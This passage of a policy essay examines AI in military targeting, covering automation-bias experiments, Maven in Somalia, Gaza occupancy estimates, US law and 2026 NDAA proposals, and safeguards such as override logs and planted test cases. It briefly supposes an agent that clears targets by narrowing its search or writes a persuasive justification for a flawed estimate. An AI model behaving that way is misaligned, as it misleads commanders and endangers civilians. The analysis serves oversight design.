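Future officers did much better in a different task. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave 236 US Army cadets at West Point 7 or 10 seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The design came from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with the 702 people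 in that sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

In the easier trials, where the picture showed enough to settle the question, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent, counting trials in which the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that their adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in training. This made little difference to the public.

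Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials. That figure is probably inflated, so it may not show that too little trust is a bigger problem than too much. The 516 trials behind it make up almost all of the easier trials with AI advice, so they seem to include many in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

The two studies' results probably differ mainly because the cadets could look at the aircraft again, but the drone participants had only a fading memory of what they had seen. A commander who sees a recent image of the target and the search settings is more like the cadets, while one who sees only the word "cleared" is more like the drone participants. Neither study tested errors of omission directly, and Holbrook and colleagues say their task was not a model of real targeting procedures. The cadets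 were students filling in a short survey for a little course credit, and they had no queue of targets to work through.

More accurate software could make analysts more likely to defer to it when it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 500 correct clearances from a no-strike list check has good reason to trust the next one, and may stop looking for schools that the list omits.

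Too little trust in automation can also lead to deaths. The American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. At Minab, commanders reportedly overrode automated warnings about old intelligence. Deference to automation therefore can't explain every failure. People under pressure to attack may accept a clearance more readily than a warning.

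Designers can try to make users think for themselves before they accept an AI's suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three of these "cognitive forcing" designs with simpler designs that only explained the suggestion. According to its full title, cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance. But the researchers expected users to like such designs less, which matters in a headquarters where staff can ask to have the extra step switched off.

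### Speed and doubt

AI has greatly reduced the time and staff that targeting requires. Kahn and colleagues describe how 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported that critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that such targeting may outpace people's ability to check it.

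Reviewing 10,000 proposed targets for 20 seconds each takes about 56 hours, which one team could finish in a few days. Reviewing them for half an hour each takes 5,000 hours. A commander who wants to attack all the targets within a week has to find many more reviewers, accept the shorter review or attack fewer targets.

What precautions are feasible depends partly on the time available, but Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that the law does not let a military skip them because of time pressure it created by choosing a faster method. This seems right for planned attacks on fixed buildings, where waiting another day often does little harm. It is less clear for a rocket launcher that will fire in five minutes, because the enemy has set the deadline.

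Speed does not have to reduce scrutiny, though. If software cuts the routine work per target from an hour to six minutes, a team with 100 targets saves 90 hours, which it could spend on the doubtful ones. The team could instead use the same total hours to process 1,000 targets, leaving no extra time for doubtful ones. Which happens depends on how many targets commanders demand.

Slow procedures can also lead to deaths. David Deptula, who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that no bomb could fall there without the personal approval of the four-star general in charge of Central Command. He blames such restrictions for the missed chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asks how many people died as a result, which nobody can answer. Working by hand doesn't guarantee time to think either, since the headquarters at Kunduz had about a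 minute to notice that the coordinates it had received were those of a hospital.

### What a person's approval adds

Houston Cantwell, a retired Air Force general, gave the magazine an example of judgement that no list or estimate would have replaced. In 2010 he was flying one of two F-16s escorting an Army convoy in Afghanistan when fighters opened fire on it from four directions as it entered a town. He said the rules of engagement and the law of war would have allowed the pilots to bomb the buildings the fire was coming from, but 500-pound bombs would have destroyed nearby buildings too. Cantwell and his wingman saw that no vehicles were exploding and decided not to bomb. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions.

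By Cantwell's account, an automated check that applied the rules correctly could have approved the bombing. The pilots also considered whether the attack was necessary yet, which they could do because they were watching the convoy. An officer who approves a summary on a screen may not have that view or the 15 minutes the pilots had.

Kate Devitt, a researcher at the University of Queensland, argues that militaries could put conscientious people in positions where layers of software nudge or push them into accepting its assessment. She calls them "cooked apples", in contrast to the "bad apples" who commit crimes deliberately. Even when approval has become a formality, the public may blame the operator for an attack that goes wrong, although the people who designed and bought the system largely determined what the operator could see and do.

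Kahn and colleagues distinguish officers who accept bad results out of habit from officers under standing orders to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants. Training officers may help with the habit, but it will not correct the orders, which are the fault of senior commanders.

The main reply to this argument is that human approval was often a formality already. General Lloyd Austin reportedly told a deputy to do what he thought best every time the deputy asked him for a higher casualty limit. People checked US air strikes largely by hand in the first 20 years of the war on terror. The United States carried out more than 91,000 strikes in that period and killed up to 48,308 civilians, according to an Airwars analysis cited in an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund website. The article also cites a 2020 study which found that most incidents of civilian harm went uninvestigated.

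That record weakens comparisons between automated checks and careful human judgement, because the human checks that software would replace weren't always careful. It does not show that automation would improve them. Where an officer already signs without reading, faster software mainly increases the number of documents the officer signs unread.

### What software could do more reliably

The argument for automation is strongest for simple tasks that staff must do every time. A program can compare each target with all three lists whenever one of them changes, at any hour, including on the first day of a war. That would prevent failures like the one at Kunduz if the program had the actual aimpoint.

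How much automation helps depends on the data it checks against. In the earlier example of 20 schools, 16 of them on the no-strike list, staff who overlook one match in eight would stop 14 of the attacks, and a program that catches every match would stop 16. Protecting the four unlisted schools requires new information.

CNA has looked for ways AI could supply it. Its researchers analysed several thousand incidents of civilian harm and proposed four functions to start with. The table adds a way each might fail.

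| Function | What the software would look for | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting passers-by | People who enter the area while the crew is watching the target | It misses people who are indoors or under trees |
| Detecting changes since the estimate | Differences between the image used for the estimate and a newer one, such as extra cars beside a building | Nobody has a newer image |
| Detecting mistaken tracking | A swap in which the crew starts following a civilian vehicle instead of the suspect's | The video breaks off when the cars meet |
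| Recognising protected symbols | A red cross or red crescent that the crew has overlooked | The clinic has no visible symbol, or fighters are misusing one |

All four functions give the crew a reason to stop. They also address errors that more precise weapons can't fix, such as mistaking civilians for fighters. CNA applied its ideas to the 2021 Kabul car strike and concluded that they might have averted the harm, but stressed that much more work was needed.

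Software could also read material that analysts have no time for, such as aid workers' reports. Palantir's engineers presented this as a main benefit of their tools. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a charity that works to reduce civilian casualties, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could help militaries improve their record. She suggested that they could use it to better model how a weapon would damage critical infrastructure, and to take more account of terrain and local building materials. Infrastructure models would help fill a gap in the American casualty worksheet, which leaves out the indirect harm from such damage.

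Spink nevertheless sees a tension between the speed that AI offers and the need to study the people who live around a target. Devitt, too, thinks that good teams of humans and AI could make it easier to comply with the law, but she expects AI to amplify whatever its builders prioritise. If engineers spend most of their time training software to recognise tanks and very little training it to recognise clinics, the software will be better at finding targets than at protecting civilians.

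### Objections to the reliability argument

CNA doubts that militaries will build what it proposes. Its researchers had not seen any military try to field equipment in order to reduce civilian harm. Armed forces often cite precision weapons as protecting civilians, but they bought those weapons to hit targets more effectively. The Australian work on recognising protected symbols is a partial exception. Maven's recent changes, which came after the Minab strike, suggest that a disaster can also create demand for such tools.

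Deptula objects that such tools do not suit a large war with China. His objection is strongest for strikes on enemy commanders in deep bunkers, where there may be no civilians to find. It is weaker for another of his examples, cutting the lines of communication between Beijing and a military headquarters in Nanjing, because those lines may run through cities and civilians will be using any railways or bridges among them.

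A large number of targets is also a reason to automate, because people could not check thousands a day by hand. The war in Iran involved far more strikes than the campaigns Deptula had in mind when he praised the tools, and a school was on the target list on the first day of the war. His objection applies more to slow checks than to fast ones. If a comparison takes a second, the time and effort go into investigating the alarms, and commanders in a desperate war may decide not to investigate them.

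Checks before launch also cannot remove every danger. An anonymous defence official told the magazine that Chinese jamming and false navigation signals could divert weapons from military targets to civilians. The no-strike check and the collateral damage estimate would both have been correct for the intended target.

Finally, a more reliable check can still lead to more civilian harm if automation also lets commanders carry out more strikes. If 2 per cent of 1,000 strikes wrongly hit civilians, that makes 20 mistakes. If automation halves the error rate to 1 per cent and commanders use the time saved to carry out 3,000 strikes, there will be 30 mistakes, and both supporters and critics of automation could cite accurate figures.

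### Maven in Somalia

The best-documented attempt to compare civilian harm before and after the introduction of targeting AI concerns Somalia, where US forces have attacked the armed group al-Shabab for years. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), Namir Shabibi's investigation for The Intercept, compares the two years before Project Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. Shabibi worked with Airwars, which collects local reports of civilian harm and published the same investigation as *Maven's dawn*. The arrival date comes from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, who found that US special forces received the software at Baledogle air base.

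The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from figures in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the article.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

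The rise in strikes accounts for most of the rise in deaths. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so only about 19 of the 79 deaths come from the higher rate. The share of strikes with reported harm rose from roughly 9 in 64 to somewhat over 30 in 153, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Maven could still have contributed to the extra deaths by causing some of the extra strikes, even if each strike was no more dangerous than before. One of its purposes was to find more targets and speed up attacks. But other changes could have had the same effect. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking officers gained the power to approve strikes, and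 the military made more use of private contractors. The Intercept names all of these factors and says AI's role is almost impossible to establish because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

The result also depends on the period. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports Airwars figures of 67 actions and at least 59 alleged civilian deaths under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and 276 actions and at least 134 alleged deaths in Trump's first term. That is 0.88 deaths per action before Trump and 0.49 in his first term. Maven was in use for about three of those four years, but an argument from these figures that it made strikes safer would be just as weak.

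The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* counts 91 to 167 deaths when limited to cases that US forces confirmed or at least two credible sources reported. The minimums in the new comparison total 104 over just four years, so they seem to include weaker reports. The US has confirmed only five deaths. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) compared the two deaths US Africa Command had then admitted with Airwars' count of 71 to 139. Later periods will be harder to study because the command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025. DeCamp's *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026) reports that the command has acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026.

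Shabibi is therefore right that there is no evidence of AI reducing harm, but the data do not show that AI increased it either. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but gave no figures for Somalia.

Maven was also a very different product at the time. According to Manson, its first detection models were right less than 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar terrain. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends, both killed, had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. The software may have correctly detected a vehicle, but someone still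 had to establish who was in it.

### Occupancy estimates in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza offers a closer parallel to an automated collateral damage estimate. In 2024, intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham, writing for the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine, that a program estimated how many civilians were still in a house. It took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's population that had supposedly left. If half the neighbourhood had gone, a house with ten residents was counted as having five. The officers said the army had watched each house in earlier campaigns to see who was there, but skipped this step in Gaza to save time.

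An average of this kind can be accurate for a neighbourhood but badly wrong for individual houses. For example, half the residents might leave a neighbourhood of ten houses that had ten people each, and the 50 who remain might gather in the two strongest houses, 25 in each. The program would still estimate five people in every house, including the eight empty ones.

Human Rights Watch has documented four Israeli digital tools, including one that tracked mobile phones to monitor whether people had left northern Gaza. It says the tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, which increases the risk to civilians. Phone tracking is especially unreliable in this war because electricity has been cut off and the network damaged, so a family that has stayed but can't charge its phones looks as if it has left.

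The Israeli military says that its systems make targeting more precise, that human analysts make the final decisions and that those decisions comply with the law of armed conflict. It has also said it assesses the expected civilian harm of each attack individually, using several methods and sources of intelligence. If that is true, the occupancy program was only one input. The military has not published a comparison of the program's estimates with the number of people actually in the buildings, which would show how much the other methods corrected those estimates.

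Commanders set the casualty limits in a separate decision. The Arab Reform Initiative cites a New York Times investigation which found that Israel had raised the number of civilian casualties it would accept in a strike from 10 to 20, and allowed more than 100 in some cases. A Washington Post investigation, as summarised by Air & Space Forces Magazine, described a rise from one civilian to 15 for each high-level Hamas operative. Either increase would have led to more deaths even with perfect estimates. With a limit of 20, the estimate of five would also have cleared an attack on a house with 25 people inside.

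Reports conflict about how much attention people gave the results. Human Rights Watch, citing Abraham's investigation, says officers spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had flagged as a suspected fighter. They often confirmed only that the target was male, and one described himself as a rubber stamp. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting by the Washington Post, think the early accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. The failure would lie with hurried reviewers if the first account is right, and with the people who wrote the rules if the second is.

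Gaza therefore gives some support to each step of the formality argument. By these accounts, commanders compared estimates with a limit, produced as many targets in a month as they once had in a year, and relied on rough averages where analysts had previously looked at the individual house. But other features of the war could explain much of the civilian harm, including the limits themselves and the bombing of crowded areas. The Arab Reform Initiative sees AI as amplifying existing failures of doctrine, and expects that better software alone would not reduce the harm.

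Neither the Somalia case nor the Gaza case involved a language-model agent that searches a no-strike list. Maven's early models detected objects in video, and the Gaza program multiplied a population by a percentage. Neither system had to read an aid agency's letter, choose which datasets to search or decide when a check was complete. An agent might have found a report of 25 people sheltering in one house and rejected the estimate of five based on the neighbourhood average. It might equally have accepted that estimate, cited it as the official figure and written a convincing argument that it was cautious.

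## What rules and design would make an automated check trustworthy?

The United States has rules on autonomous weapons, civilian harm and the legal review of new weapons, but no public rule limits how often a program may wrongly clear a protected site for attack. Congress spent much of 2026 debating new rules for military AI, while the Pentagon cut the staff who could have identified errors in its no-strike lists.

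### American rules that apply now

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023, governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), that phrase has lacked a clear definition.

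The directive generally doesn't cover an agent that checks targets for a person to approve, because the agent is not a weapon. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes this gap. The directive concerns decisions people make when using an autonomous weapon, but in Iran US forces used AI well before that stage, to plan strikes. A launcher and an automated check would probably count together as an autonomous weapon if the launcher fired whenever the check came back clear, but probably not if an officer had to press a button first, even if the officer spent only ten seconds on each target.

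Weapons review has a similar limit. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy. A program that searches a no-strike list isn't obviously any of these. A lawyer could argue that software that shapes the choice of targets is part of a method of warfare, but a review would only assess whether forces can use the tool lawfully, not whether it found a particular school. The supplier might also replace the language model a month after the review.

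The civilian harm policy fits these checks better because it covers the effects of operations, whatever tools the staff use. Congress ordered the policy in 2019 and the Pentagon published it in 2023 as DoD Instruction 3000.17, according to Madison Hunke of the Center for Civilians in Conflict. The Joint Chiefs have a companion instruction, CJCSI 5840.01. The policy is meant to help commanders understand where civilians are, reduce the risk to them, investigate harm and learn from it. Just Security reported in July 2026 that the framework was still formally intact but had lost most of its resources, and that it was unclear how it related to the proposed AI laws.

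The defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 may lead to better testing. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. But a no-strike check also depends on the database and the search settings, so a general score for the model would not be enough.

### What Congress has proposed

Most of the 2026 proposals are now tied to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), Congress's annual defence policy bill. The table draws mainly on Just Security's survey of the bills.

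| Proposal | What it would require | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| House NDAA, section 1524 | New policy for AI that recommends or influences the use of force, covering testing, audit trails and human intervention | House passed it in July; no final bill known |
| House NDAA, section 1502 | A programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities | As above |
| Senate NDAA, section 1647 | Human supervision, records of target selection data and logic, realistic tests, a repository of failures | Committee approved it in June; Democrats blocked the bill in July |
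| Senate NDAA, section 1653 | Regulations that keep a clear, accountable human chain of command | As above |
| Coons and Reed bill | Testing and review of autonomous weapons and military AI | Main basis for section 1647 |
| Kelly bill | Operator training and retention of targeting records | Partly included in the Senate NDAA |
| Schiff bill | A designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements; tests with realistic civilian presence | Separate bill, not known to have passed |
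| Gillibrand bill | Further human review of uncertain or anomalous results | Separate bill, not known to have passed |
| Slotkin bill | No lethal force by autonomous weapons without human judgement, unless the Secretary of Defense grants a waiver | Senate NDAA has the ban without the waiver |
| Kelly and Cotton bill | A study of how AI affects the skills and performance of military staff | Separate bill, not known to have passed |

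The House passed its NDAA by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). Democrats had blocked the Senate version the week before because they objected to the war in Iran, not to the AI provisions. The House also decided to attach a disputed voting law to its bill, which made agreement harder.

The Senate committee's version, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), went onto the Senate calendar on 15 June. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) still compared that version with the bill the House had passed, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A week later, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urged legislators to include strong safeguards. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026)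 called for a vote on 17 November. Negotiators usually finish a compromise in December or January, so the AI sections could still change or disappear.

The House provision would reach these checks most directly. Its draft covered AI systems for "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation". Staff compare targets with the no-strike lists during target development and estimate collateral damage during weaponeering, when they match a weapon to the target. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the extension would be a "big change". But the provision only requires the Pentagon to write a policy. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* lists the subjects the policy must cover, such as approval and auditability, and leaves the standards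 to the department.

The Senate text is more detailed but fits weapons better than automated checks. Senator Mark Kelly first proposed "ultimate human responsibility" in his own bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. He then had a provision added to the NDAA, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026). In the Senate version, the term includes a commander's ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". A no-strike check uses no force, so the officer would see nothing to terminate if the check wrongly showed a school as clear.

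Just Security also points out that none of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment, before an AI system is used, of how it may affect civilians. Most of the reporting rules concern technical failures. If a program correctly searches a database that still lists a school as a barracks, it has worked as designed, and the error might never reach the incident repository.

### The people who find and correct records

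The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence has a basis in law, so the administration cannot formally close it without Congress. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that officials nevertheless received an order on the first day of President Trump's new term to plan for its closure. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that seven civilians and two service members remained of the center's 40 staff by the end of 2025. US Central Command's own civilian harm team shrank from ten people to one.

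Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in May 2026 that the department's civilian protection work was largely inactive and that the department could no longer adequately protect civilians or track harm to them.

Before the cuts to the civilian protection programme, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's department polled top commanders on three options: a 65 per cent cut in staff, a small central office, or no programme. According to a reporter interviewed for WJCT's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026), every commander rejected cuts and supported a robust programme. Current and former officials from both parties told ProPublica that dropping these protections was part of a wider move towards more aggression and less accountability.

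The center developed its AI assistant and scrapped a database of civilian harm records while it was losing its staff. The Pentagon gave Turse only limited replies about these changes. By late August, the Pentagon was considering partially restoring the programme.

If the assistant's reported 97 per cent time saving held for all validation work, nine people using it could do the validation work of 300 people working by hand (9 ÷ 0.03). That would more than make up for the lost staff. But validation begins only once someone has a report to validate. The assistant does not build the contacts through which an aid agency mentions a new clinic, and it has no authority to settle a dispute between two intelligence offices about what a building is.

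A no-strike list also becomes less accurate if nobody updates it. Suppose a region has 10,000 protected sites, and 300 of them open, close, move or change use each year. If staff find and record 250 of these changes, the list gains 50 errors a year. If they record only 50, it gains 250 a year, and after six years 1,500 records are wrong or missing.

Software can reduce the backlog by flagging suspicious records, as Maven now does. Each alert still needs a person who can investigate it and get the database changed, which never happened with the analyst's note at Minab.

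### Stopping when data are missing or old

A check should block a target when a record is missing or has expired, and keep it blocked until a named person has reviewed newer evidence. That would prevent the kind of override reported at Minab. American procedure already has a similar rule for targets that nobody has positively identified. Among the bills, Senator Gillibrand's comes closest to extending that rule, because it would send uncertain results to a person for further review.

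Reviewing targets with expired records would cause delays when analysts have the most targets to check. US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to Just Security. If 15 per cent of 1,000 targets had expired records and each took 20 minutes to review, the reviews would take 50 hours of work, or five hours for ten analysts. That seems manageable. Waiting for a satellite to pass over or for clouds to clear could take much longer.

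Under an expiry rule, people may also renew the date without looking at the building. The check should therefore show at least three dates for each record: when someone last observed the site, entered the information and compared it with other evidence. An entry that an analyst edited last week may rest on an observation from 2013. At Minab, reviews left the old label in place, so a single "last reviewed" date would have been falsely reassuring.

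The source matters as much as the date, because it shows when several reports repeat one informant. The House provision would require traceability, and the Pentagon could write the policy to include this information. The main problems are crowded screens and secrecy. If an allied officer isn't allowed to know where a report came from, the display could give only the date and type of source.

### Control over the list and the settings

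The regional commander who controls the no-strike list is also responsible for winning the campaign. Staff in a hurry may find it easier to reclassify a building than to argue about it. Megan Ezekannagha's proposal that units name who must approve such changes would help. Giving approval authority to an office outside the command would go further by protecting the list from pressure to produce targets.

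The rule would slow decisions when a site's status really does change. If fighters move rockets into a school, an office in another time zone may take hours to agree that it has become a lawful target. The existing exceptions for troops under fire and for confirmed, time-sensitive targets would reduce the problem. The rule could also let many people add a site provisionally but very few remove one.

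The agent should not have permission to edit the no-strike list, remove a dataset or shorten the search radius. Otherwise it can clear a target by searching less, which is the main weakness of having an agent run the check. It could safely be allowed to widen a search.

A wider search flags more conflicts. Doubling the radius quadruples the area, so in a city with evenly spread schools and clinics, five conflicts would become about 20. A person would then have to decide which of those sites the weapon could affect. Fixed settings can also stay wrong for months if nobody reviews them.

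### Logging overrides

People will sometimes have good reason to override a check. The log should record who did so, why, and on what evidence. It should also record the exact version of the list and software, because someone may correct the database before an investigator sees it. These records guard against exceptions made quietly, like the one the task force reportedly used at Tabqa.

Senator Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records about targeting decisions, and the Senate NDAA would require systems to maintain records of "target selection data and logic". Just Security notes that the bills give little guidance on what information an investigator would need to reconstruct a decision made with AI.

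Typing a reason takes less than a minute, but officers may just type a stock phrase such as "operational necessity". They may also hesitate to dismiss a false alarm if their name is recorded. Sending every override to a higher headquarters would help only if someone there reads them. Even simple counts of overrides would be useful. If one headquarters overrode 40 per cent of its warnings about old data and another overrode 5 per cent, either their data or their habits must differ.

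### Planting known test cases

When a check misses a school, its output looks the same as if no school were there, so a unit cannot learn the check's miss rate by watching the system work. The unit can instead plant invented targets whose correct results it already knows and count how many the check clears by mistake. Airport security services use a similar test, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

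A few tests prove little. If a program really missed 5 per cent of protected sites, it would still have nearly a 5 per cent chance of finding all of 60 planted ones:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

Ruling out a miss rate of 1 per cent with similar confidence takes about 300 test cases without an error (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049).

The choice of test cases matters more than their number. If testers take their schools from the no-strike list, they measure only whether the program can match records, and it may score 100 per cent while missing every school that the list omits. They should take some sites from a separate source, such as an aid agency's register or a survey on the ground. Difficult cases should include a school inside a military fence and a clinic with a slightly wrong location. Just Security describes real strikes that could serve as models for testing software that interprets video. An American drone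 in Kabul and an Israeli missile near the Lebanese border both killed people who had been handling water jugs, and Israeli forces hit a visibly marked aid convoy in Gaza.

Senator Schiff's bill would require tests with a realistic civilian presence. Senator Slotkin's would allow a waiver for an autonomous weapon only if its error rate were no higher than a trained person's. That comparison would be informative for a no-strike check, but it would require giving the same cases to human analysts, and nobody has published the analysts' miss rate.

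A target planted to test the checker must never reach a weapon, so it needs a marking that the final release system can detect and the checker can't. Testing also takes staff time. The Senate NDAA would give much of the work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

### Comparing estimates with what happened

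Test cases can show whether software checks a no-strike list correctly, but testing its damage estimates requires comparing them with the results of real strikes. Larry Lewis has called for this comparison for years. Suppose investigators examined 200 strikes that were estimated to cause no civilian casualties and found civilian deaths in 14. If 11 of those 14 had hit apartment buildings at night, analysts would know which population figures to correct first. Without the comparison, software could repeat the same underestimate thousands of times.

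Investigators would have to choose the strikes at random. Reviewing only those that drew complaints would make the estimates look worse than they are, and reviewing only those with good aerial video would miss people who died indoors. Investigators would also need access to witnesses, hospital records or groups that collect local reports. This work is expensive, and the Pentagon has dismissed many of the people who might have done it. According to Just Security, none of the bills deals with reviews after a strike in which AI contributed to civilian harm.

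### The objection that safeguards cause delay

Bill Bender, a retired general who was the Air Force's chief information officer, supports oversight by Congress but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that needless limits on AI could lead to missed opportunities. He expects it will be hard to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves. His concern is fair for rules that specify an error rate or type of model. The House committee's summary partly addresses it by calling for "rapid revalidation", which could let a unit test an updated system without repeating the entire approval. The same bill would create a framework for deploying new models faster, so the two provisions could conflict.

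David Deptula's doubts about a war with China also apply to these safeguards. In its 2022 action plan on civilian harm, the Pentagon called the plan suitable for both counterterrorism and a large war, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, but no large war between major powers has tested that claim.

Delay matters much less for buildings than for moving targets, because staff can check buildings in peacetime. At Minab they had more than a decade to do so. Much of the delay that commanders fear on the first day of a war comes from not doing this work beforehand.

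Clark's remarks to the magazine suggest another drawback of removing people. In conventional planning, many specialists check one another's work as they go, while the reasons for an AI system's choice may be almost impossible to follow. Replacing ten planners with an agent and one approving officer saves time partly by removing those informal checks, so some of the time saved would have to go into formal ones.

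### Who answers for a false clearance?

Suppose a program clears a school for attack because an analyst entered the wrong function code eight years ago. A vendor wrote the program, an official accepted it, a staff officer chose the settings and a commander approved the strike. The program cannot bear legal responsibility. Just Security notes that states and commanders remain responsible when forces use AI, and that individuals can still be criminally responsible in some cases, but that it may be much harder to establish who was at fault.

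The state is the most clearly responsible, because it answers under international law for the conduct of its armed forces. An individual's guilt depends largely on what that person knew or should have known. A commander who relied on a well-tested check with current data may have committed no crime even if children died, but one who dismissed a warning that the data had expired would find it much harder to argue innocence. Safeguards therefore create evidence for or against the people who use them, which may be one reason some officers would prefer not to have them.

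Schiff's bill would designate an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements. This would prevent people from shifting blame to one another, but it could also punish the commander for a database error that he or she had no means of checking. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking every AI agent to an identified legal person in a register and checking the agent's authority each time it acts. The design is mainly for businesses and governments, though it has a part on defence. It would make it easier to find out who had authorised an agent and to withdraw that authority. It would not identify who left a school under the wrong code, because the agent would have been acting within its authority.

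A more practical arrangement would assign responsibility for each part of the check before anyone uses it. One office would be responsible for the accuracy of the list, another for the software and its settings, and the commander for the decision to attack and any override. The log would then show where a false clearance began. This would be fair only if the office in charge of the list had enough people to maintain it.

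Families of the dead may get little from any of these arrangements. American law bars most damages claims over the military's combat activities in wartime, and some courts have extended similar protection to contractors. The Pentagon can make condolence payments without admitting fault, but only after acknowledging the harm. The inspector general found that the Pentagon could no longer track such harm adequately.
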